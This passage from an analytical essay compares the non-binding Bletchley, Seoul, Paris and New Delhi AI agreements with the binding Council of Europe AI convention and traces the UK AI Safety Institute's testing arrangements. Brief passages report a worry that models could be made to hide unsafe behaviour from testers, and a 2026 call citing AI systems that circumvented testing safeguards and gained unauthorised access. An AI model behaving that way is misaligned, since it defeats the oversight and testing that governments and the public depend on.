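Sunak's question about understanding fits the preparation explanation better, because officials could study the models first and write a law once they knew what to require. However, he did not say what discovery would lead him to legislate or when he would reconsider the question. The words "in any case" also suggest that he thought the principle was sufficient on its own.

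The speech was mainly about British law, but its reasoning probably applies to the declaration too. A prime minister who opposes early legislation at home is unlikely to ask 27 other countries for a treaty, and Sunak told his audience that he would push for an "international statement about the nature of these risks". His party had a majority in the House of Commons, so he did not lack the power to legislate in Britain.

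Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Sunak the same day in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023). He called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how it works and mapping its social and ethical risks. He also argued that if governments wait to regulate a technology until they understand its effects, as Sunak proposed, companies decide what is possible and acceptable, and the law can only react. He pointed to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and to non-discrimination laws, which set out what a society expects regardless of what the technology can do.

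Mittelstadt's examples work well for harms that people already recognise. A government can ban discrimination, for instance, without explaining how a hiring algorithm works. The examples work less well for the risks the summit was about, because in 2023 nobody could specify which test result would show that a model was too dangerous to release. But a government can still require companies to hand over models for testing, or to report what they find, without knowing the results in advance. Sunak's question is therefore a good argument against detailed safety standards in 2023, but a poor one against testing and reporting requirements.

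Other Oxford academics raised the issue of the companies' influence. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thought the speech sounded "curiously similar" to the views of big technology firms, and argued that no industry can regulate itself. Sunak had met the companies' leaders before he announced his policy, and he needed their cooperation to test their models, though the similarity does not show that they talked him into it.

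There was also a practical argument for British restraint. In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) warned that strict national rules on developing AI could drive developers abroad or leave them behind foreign competitors. They also warned that Britain's light touch could reduce its influence if the United States and the EU agreed on prescriptive rules. But if national rules mainly move developers between countries, a worried government has more reason to seek binding international rules, and Sunak did not seek either kind.

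### The price of breadth

Fortune (2023) called the declaration "a compromise between frenemies and outright rivals" and found few firm commitments in it. Sunak had about five months between announcing the summit and agreeing a text, and he wanted the United States, China and the EU all to accept it.

Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor, criticised inviting China to the summit. Sunak defended the invitation in his speech, saying that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He told the summit that Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

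Wu also told the opening session that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, took this as a reference to the American chip restrictions, which Washington had extended on 17 October. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China but which some people in the West had begun to see as a security risk. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Drexel said it would be a mistake to think the two countries were coming together on AI, because the United States had "declared something close to economic war".

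Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without good relations. Rivalry does not rule out a binding agreement, then, but that treaty took years to negotiate. A duty to test frontier models would have raised the question of who checks American and Chinese laboratories. It is hard to see how the two governments could have settled that by November, so a binding agreement on testing was out of reach in the time available, whatever Sunak had wanted.

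The American and British governments did not agree on everything either. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. According to Data Center Knowledge, she urged other countries to address the full range of AI risks, not only catastrophic ones. The declaration covers both catastrophic and other risks, which may partly explain why its passages on privacy, bias and human rights are long for a summit about frontier AI.

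### The statement on testing

A smaller group, without China, met on the second day and discussed testing models before release. This group might have been able to agree on more, so comparing its outcome with the declaration gives a rough check on how much the range of signatories mattered.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI also took part.

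China did not join the statement on testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed it, but none of them is on the official list. The confusion may come partly from uncertainty over who attended the summit's second day. A news report at the time, *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, said China was absent that day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, even though Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants. Wu may well have attended, but that does not mean that China accepted the statement.

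The smaller group reached a more specific agreement that models should be tested before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to share results with other countries where the developer would release the model.

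But the statement is no more binding than the declaration. The governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and they will share results where they can do this "safely, securely and appropriately". Ten friendly countries and the EU also chose a non-binding text, so China's presence cannot be the main reason the declaration was non-binding. The comparison is imperfect, since this group had just as little time and included companies, which cannot sign treaties. It still suggests that leaving China out would have made the declaration more detailed but not more binding.

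British documents differ on what the companies promised. In the statement on testing, the companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments. In the chair's summary, published the same day, they "agreed that they would support" independent testing of the next version of their models. A government press release described a "ground-breaking plan". The arrangement was voluntary, although UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that it was unclear whether it was voluntary or binding. The Labour Party, then in opposition, announced the same day that it would make such tests compulsory if it won power.

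According to the chair's summary, "multiple participants" at Bletchley suggested that the existing voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". The summary also records a suggestion that developers should, in some circumstances, have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and that governments should be able to test models during training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

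This is the best evidence from Bletchley for the preparation explanation, because it shows that some participants saw the pledges as temporary. But the evidence is limited. The summary does not identify the speakers, who may have been from academia or civil society groups rather than governments, and "in due course" does not set a date. The declaration, which the governments agreed word for word, contains nothing similar.

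### The AI Safety Institute and what companies let it test

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) on the second day of the summit as a successor to his taskforce. It was the first government body of its kind, and its first task was to prepare to test the models that companies would release in 2024.

At the Downing Street meeting in May, Sunak had already got OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let British officials examine their latest models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access", a phrase the two sides had negotiated without settling what it meant in practice. According to TIME, British officials then asked for the model weights, and the companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then demand them too. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could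 do their planned tests through a chat interface. They thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to risk losing access altogether.

Testing models on the companies' own computers remained a problem because the companies could watch. Some researchers worried that a company might use what it saw to make a model hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone with a dangerous virus, for example, they could ask about a harmless one that required similar skills.

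The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to UK AISI. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. TIME identified the three as Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three came from the companies that had promised access in May 2023, months before the summit. Other early tests may not have been made public, but the known cases do not show that the Bletchley statement persuaded any other company to give access to its models. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the statement was shallow for these three companies, since they had already agreed to do what it called for.

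Companies could also still decide whether to give the institute access to their models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without letting the institute test it first. In August of that year, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its international safety pledges. Google could answer that the Bletchley texts covered only the "next generation" of models after November 2023, although it had made further promises at a later summit. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) noted that no rulebook required developers to share their models for evaluation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

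The institute's position had improved by 2026, at least with Anthropic. In April, that company decided not to release its model Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By then it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. But it still had no regulatory power, and the companies did not tell it how they trained their best models.

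The institute often keeps its results private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed a model in response. It also cannot certify that a model is safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks. He also said that in "a purely voluntary regime" it was hard to avoid needing good relations with the companies. Officials who can lose their access at any time have a reason not to press for more. Irving's remark about relations with the companies is the most direct evidence that the non-binding form affected what the British government could do.

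Other governments copied the idea. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, and by November 2024 UK AISI counted ten such bodies in an international network. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted eight a year later and called the British institute the only well-resourced one among them. The American body was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, while UK AISI lists funding of £66 million a year. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

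### The scientific report and the next summits

Sunak wanted an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments seek a scientific consensus on the climate. The countries at the summit would nominate its members. Britain instead commissioned the work itself, asking Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing of a "State of the Science" report. All the countries at the summit, including China, welcomed this. Their representatives would sit on an advisory panel.

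Britain planned for the report to summarise existing research, not produce new findings. A summary could still help governments write laws, since it would address the ignorance Sunak complained of. The climate precedent is encouraging, because governments created the IPCC in 1988 and agreed a climate treaty four years later. But Sunak cited the IPCC as a way to reach scientific consensus and did not mention the treaty.

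Britain had hoped for follow-up meetings every six months. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full one a year later. The governments did not set up a secretariat or give anyone the task of drafting rules, so each host would be free to choose a different focus for its summit.

### Optics or a shared premise

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, called the outcome a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* said there was a clear lack of steps towards regulation. Other critics thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union objected to the exclusion of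 workers and trade unions, even though employers were already using AI widely.

Defenders judged the summit mainly by who had agreed. The Carnegie Endowment called it "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement", partly because it mistakenly believed that China had joined the statement on testing. It also credited the summit with prompting action by others, including Biden's executive order and the G7 code. The summit may have affected their timing, but it did not cause them. The G7 leaders had started their process before Sunak announced the summit, and the White House was already preparing its order in July.

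In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, called it "tremendously heartening" that countries from Kenya to the United States and China agreed on the declaration's priorities. He took this as a sign of more room for agreement than people often assume. A government that has endorsed a statement about catastrophic harm will also find it harder to dismiss the subject later.

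The critics are right about the text, which would have let every government carry on as before. The value of the shared premise depends on whether disagreement about the risks had prevented binding rules. It may have done so for some of the countries at Bletchley, but not for Britain, whose prime minister accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and still opposed early regulation on principle. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thought the real test would be cooperation on "concrete governance steps", and hoped that the next summit would agree on international standards and monitoring.

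## A binding treaty from the same period: the Council of Europe convention

When Britain circulated its draft of the Bletchley Declaration in October 2023, many of the governments that received it were already negotiating a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The EU, the United States, Canada and Japan joined the member states in the talks, so every G7 government was working on a binding text and a non-binding one at the same time. The treaty is the best available evidence of what a binding agreement between them would have looked like.

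### An early start

The Council of Europe chose a binding treaty before there was much pressure to act quickly. In September 2019 it set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and in December 2020 the committee recommended a new binding convention over a non-binding text. A successor committee started work in January 2022 and received its mandate to negotiate that June, five months before the release of ChatGPT. This chronology comes from *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on press reports, including Euractiv's, and on seven interviews, mostly with people involved in the talks.

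The EU then held up the negotiations because it was still writing the AI Act and did not want the treaty to contradict it. According to Hoxtell, European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The negotiators finished the text in March 2024. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

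The hard bargaining therefore took about a year, compared with five months for the G7 code. The longer timeline did not rule out a treaty, but the convention's negotiators could build on more than two years of preparatory work. Governments starting from nothing after the Hiroshima summit would have needed longer.

### The dispute over companies

From early in the talks, the United States wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI, including use by companies acting on their behalf. Around the start of June 2023, the American delegation proposed letting each country choose whether to extend the treaty to other companies in its territory. Negotiators called this the opt-in model. The EU preferred an opt-out model, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a country exempted them.

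Hoxtell reports that the American reasons were mainly domestic. Congress was still debating what to do about AI, and the Biden administration did not want to act first. The administration could set rules for federal agencies and their contractors under existing law, but it had little authority over other companies' AI. The American negotiators insisted that Washington could sign only under the opt-in model. They still wanted a treaty, partly because they hoped democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, which could help in the rivalry with China.

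The lack of authority explains why the United States would not promise to regulate its companies, but not why it rejected the opt-out model, which would have let it sign the treaty and exempt them. The two models differed mainly in how much they would embarrass the United States. Under an opt-out, it would have had to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty, which Hoxtell notes it avoided under the final arrangement.

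Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel supported the American position even though their governments faced different legal constraints at home. Britain's government, for example, had a majority in the House of Commons, and Canada's had already proposed an AI law. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the talks reached a stalemate at a meeting on 23–26 January 2024, when the five countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

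Four of the seven G7 members were thus resisting binding duties for companies less than three months after Bletchley. The public records of the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration contain no comparable evidence. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* pointed out during the final week of talks that the United States, Canada and Japan had no vote at the Council of Europe. They had influence because the others wanted them to sign.

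Companies seem to have played little part in the Strasbourg negotiations. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that sent representatives, but Hoxtell found that they mostly held back because the governments' preferences were already close to theirs. Corporate attendance dropped considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. The companies valued a binding treaty on human rights, as long as it fitted the OECD's principles and the AI Act and did not impose heavy new burdens. This only weakly supports the company-preference explanation, because the companies got an acceptable result but there is no sign that they got it by lobbying the negotiators. They may have lobbied in national capitals instead, and Hoxtell interviewed only one private-sector representative.

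### What governments gave up for a binding text

Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) contains the compromise on companies. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare which option it has chosen, but it can change its declaration at any time.

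The range of appropriate measures is very wide. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says that the duty does not necessarily require new legislation and that parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore meet a binding duty with non-binding pledges. The Biden administration could plausibly have cited the White House commitments as its way of addressing the risks from private companies, and the treaty would then have required nothing more from OpenAI or Google.

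The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously called the separate approach for companies "a significant loophole". It urged the Council's member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the American approach "seemed to have won this round" because the negotiators put broad participation ahead of wider scope. The EU did secure a requirement that every party address the private sector and state publicly how it will do so.

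The two sides reversed positions on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover. According to Hoxtell, American officials reasoned that governments that respect human rights should not make exceptions for security, and that covering it would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted the same limits. The EU could not agree because its member states gave the Commission no mandate to include it. They regard national security as their own responsibility under the EU's founding treaty and had just insisted on excluding it from the AI Act.

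The EU prevailed on national security. Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The article also excludes national defence altogether. The two most influential negotiators had each removed the duties hardest for them to accept at home.

The wording of the remaining duties is general. The word "shall" runs through the treaty, but most of the articles require a party only to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some end. The Council of Europe explains that "maintain" allows a party to rely on laws it already has, that the measures may themselves be non-binding, and that the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations. Some articles are weaker still:

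- Parties must take measures to promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate".
- They are "called upon to enable" supervised environments for testing AI, which is a recommendation inside a binding text.
- They must assess the need for a ban or moratorium on certain uses of AI, but only where they themselves consider those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

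The convention was very shallow for the EU by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Hoxtell reports that European officials knew complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, and that this knowledge guided their whole approach. They could accept loose wording, which they hoped would attract more signatures, because their own companies would face stricter rules anyway.

The treaty could require real changes in some other countries. Parties must set up or designate independent bodies with enough powers and resources to oversee compliance. If an AI system may significantly affect people's human rights, they must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. A government that uses software to decide who receives welfare payments would have to create these procedures if it had none.

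No international court enforces the convention. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties try to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

The treaty's vagueness probably has causes besides its binding form. It covers every kind of AI system, and its negotiators came from 57 countries with different legal traditions, so a non-binding text from the same group might have been nearly as general. The dispute over companies is better evidence that the binding form weakened the treaty. In October 2023, during that dispute, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan endorsed the G7 code's detailed guidance for developers, but they refused to let a treaty cover companies by default. They accepted a binding text only with less substance, without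 the default coverage of companies that mattered most for frontier AI.

### Risk assessment in the treaty and in the G7 code

The Council of Europe lists the 2023 Hiroshima code among the documents the convention's negotiators took into account, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year among those that inspired them. Both the convention and the code deal with assessing the risks of AI systems, but they set quite different expectations for frontier developers.

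| | Convention | G7 code |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Governments that ratify it | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems |
| Risks to assess | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Several named dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and models that train other models |
| Testing before release | Governments must require it "where appropriate" | Developers should do it, and test again after release |
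| Outside testers | Not in the articles; the explanatory report mentions independent auditors as an option | Recommended |
| After a risk is found | Governments must have measures to prevent and reduce risks | Developers should reduce the risk and not deploy systems that pose substantial risks |
| Legal force | Binding on parties once in force | None |

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under the G7 code, the developer should test the model for that ability before release, partly through independent outsiders, and reduce the risk it finds. Under the convention, the developer would have to act only if its home country had ratified the treaty and chosen to deal with companies through compulsory rules. Those rules would also have to cover this kind of model, and the government would have to consider testing appropriate.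 Even then, the test would concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could argue that a serious cyberattack threatens all three, but the treaty's articles do not mention cyberattacks or weapons.

The convention also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. This is a large exemption for frontier AI, because someone could steal an unreleased model or its developers could lose control of it. Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover early research, but Hoxtell reports that government officials broadly resisted because they feared stifling innovation. Once a developer releases a system, the system's design and development should in principle comply with the convention too.

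Following the non-binding G7 code would therefore require more of a frontier developer than complying with the binding convention. But the convention is far more useful to someone whose benefits a public agency has cut based on an algorithm's recommendation, because the G7 code gives that person nowhere to complain.

### Many signatures and one ratification

The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel and six smaller European states signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Because the EU had signed on behalf of its members, including France, Germany and Italy, the signatures then covered the whole G7. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 20 states and the EU.

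The convention needs ratification, not just signatures, to become binding. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified it in March 2026, so *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) described it as non-binding for the time being.

The EU was the first to ratify the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). EU governments approved the conclusion of the treaty in April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The treaty still needed four more ratifications, and because the EU is not a member state of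 the Council of Europe, at least three of them had to come from member states.

In June 2026 the Council of Europe still listed the EU as the only party. Even if four others had ratified that month, the convention could not have entered into force before October, more than two years after its adoption.

This delay supports the speed explanation better than the year of bargaining does. Ratification was slow even though the treaty required little of most signatories. Britain, for example, could have ratified without imposing any new duty on companies, but it had not done so by June 2026. The United States may never ratify, and Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Anyone who wanted rules in force by 2024 had good reason not to rely on a treaty.

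### Whether a frontier AI treaty would have gone better

These governments produced the convention within seven months of Bletchley, which rules out the strongest defence of the 2023 texts, that no binding agreement on AI was possible between them. But the convention is a human rights treaty planned before most politicians had heard of frontier AI, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed attempt to control the most capable models.

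A treaty limited to frontier models might have been more precise. It would have covered perhaps a dozen developers instead of every public agency and business that uses AI, and its drafters could have named particular tests. But the United States objected to binding duties even when they would have applied to companies everywhere, and this treaty's duties would have applied mainly to American ones. The national security exemption would also have been harder to settle, because governments want some of the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, such as finding security flaws, for themselves.

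The Council of Europe also could not easily have accommodated China, whose agreement was one of the main achievements of Bletchley. China took no part in negotiating the convention, so it can join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the unanimous consent of its parties.

The convention could still become a basis for stricter rules. It is a framework convention, and its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could include frontier models. The Council of Europe also records that the drafters expect parties to develop their approaches over time if they choose to cover companies through "other appropriate measures". This follows the same reasoning as the preparation explanation, although the convention is itself binding. Under the treaty, the conference of the parties considers additions, but it will not exist until the convention enters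 into force.

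## The summit agreements after Bletchley

At Bletchley, the governments left the agenda of each later summit to its host. South Korea and Britain held the next one in May 2024, followed by France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Later agreements should have become more precise or more binding if the 2023 texts were a first stage, but less substantial or focused on other subjects if governments had agreed on little beyond the wording. Both happened to some extent, among different groups of signatories.

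### Seoul: thresholds that companies set themselves

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list extended well beyond the American firms of July 2023 to include Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

The companies first affirmed a set of "current best practices", according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. These are the eight White House promises in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI to address the world's greatest challenges.

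The rest of the text was new. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, to check whether a model had reached them, and to explain how it would keep the risk below them. If nothing could keep the risk below a threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House commitments had contained no promise to act on test results.

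But each company chose its own thresholds. One developer might consider a model intolerable if it gives a chemistry student serious help with a nerve agent, while another might consider it intolerable only if it could guide a novice through every step. The same model could cross the first threshold and not the second without either developer breaking its commitment. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

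On the second day, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including for AI that could help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government. China was not one of them. The thresholds were supposed to be the common standard, and would have been more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments were due to propose them over the following months, but two and a half years later the signatories of a new declaration in Paris still had no shared risk limits.

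A smaller group of leaders issued the Seoul Declaration. Its signatories were the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the statement on testing at Bletchley (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

Yoshua Bengio, who was chairing the scientific report Britain had commissioned, welcomed the company commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". His remark fits the preparation explanation, although he spoke as a scientist and not for a government that could legislate.

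### How many companies delivered on time

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This deadline made the commitments easier to check than the 2023 texts, which had set none for companies.

The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise. It gave six companies an F and its best grade, a B-, to Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more generous count in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, ten of the sixteen had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

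The two counts differ because the companies promised to do more than publish a document. For example, METR lists Meta and xAI among the companies with published policies, but The Midas Project counted both among the ten that fell short.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish one required little of them. The other seven wrote theirs afterwards, most of them within days of the deadline. That timing is good evidence that the promise affected what they did, and no one could show as much for the White House commitments. A deadline and the prospect of public embarrassment appear to have been enough to make Amazon, Microsoft and Meta publish frameworks without any legal duty, though European rules then in preparation may have contributed.

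The pressure did not last. In December 2025 METR still listed the same six companies as having published nothing: the four original signatories and two later ones, 01.AI and Minimax. Companies that had missed the deadline evidently saw little reason to publish late. The six included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted. China's government had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, so the Chinese companies may have faced less pressure at home, but that does not explain why Mistral and Inflection published nothing.

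A published framework also does not necessarily constrain a company much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, and the scores were low. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a young field, since they were comparing AI companies with industries that have decades of practice in managing risk. More seriously, they found that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word.

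An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could answer part of that question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews. The Seoul commitments did not require them. Companies had to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing their adherence "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

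### Paris: a longer list and a different subject

The main result of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed it, more than twice as many as at Bletchley. The signatories set out goals on access to AI, jobs, market concentration and energy use. They noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not add the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

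The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's non-binding statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He was objecting to the direction of the whole process. The statement could not have regulated anyone, but the new American administration apparently did not want to endorse even its aims.

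Britain gave nearly the opposite reason, that the text was too thin. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the first applies equally to the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted and which also left open how anyone would govern AI. The second is more convincing, because at Bletchley the governments had at least named cybersecurity and biotechnology as their main concerns. Some people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Its stated reasons do not settle the matter, since a government doing that would be unlikely to say so.

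The refusals removed little from the statement, but they suggest that support for the earlier texts depended on which government was in office. In Seoul, the American government had agreed to develop limits on dangerous models. Nine months later, a new American government refused to sign the Paris statement, even though it contained no such limits.

### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, drew still more support. More than eighty countries endorsed its declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. The declaration dealt with spreading the benefits of AI through skills, scientific research and wider access to computing, and its initiatives were voluntary.

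The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the declaration, which is probably the clearest sign of how little the declaration required. A long list of signatories can be evidence that an agreement requires little, if governments with opposite policies can all sign it without changing anything.

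Leading developers also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages. Both would be useful, particularly in countries where few people speak English. But they are much less demanding than the Seoul commitments, because a company can keep them without delaying a product or withholding a model.

### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

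In September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission returned to the subject of dangerous models by signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They could point to actual events, whereas the governments at Bletchley had relied mostly on forecasts of what "may arise".

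The signatories called on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Neither request creates a duty, and it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since the signatories addressed that request to companies rather than legislatures. Still, no earlier summit text had proposed an institution with a role in verification.

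About half of the twenty countries calling for compulsory tests had been at Bletchley. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing, so the group did not include the governments with direct authority over OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 21 countries by the next day. Governments can call for compulsory tests much more easily when most of the companies that would have to undergo them are in other countries.

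Some of those companies also signed the next agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The text stayed open to endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

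Several of its promises are more exact than anything governments agreed in 2023:

- Developers commit to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments commit to offer confidential channels through which company employees can report systemic risks without retaliation.
- The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

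The shutdown promise applies while a model exists but nobody outside the company can use it, a period that the Council of Europe convention largely exempts. An outsider could also check whether a government has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but could not check whether it had kept a resolution to "intensify" cooperation.

Other parts are weaker than they first appear. The signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds no obligation where no such standards exist, or where the law already requires companies to meet them. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". The signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether a new mechanism would help countries report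 incidents to each other.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the declaration has no shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was weak. The text also has no deadlines, which is a step backwards from Seoul, where the deadline was the part of the commitments that demonstrably worked. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although both companies had signed in Seoul.

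The French and Canadian governments published different versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the version on the French presidency's website, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version has the same sentence without "verification". This may be a clerical error, but a government that disliked verification could cite the Canadian version, whereas the parties to a treaty normally establish which wording is authentic.

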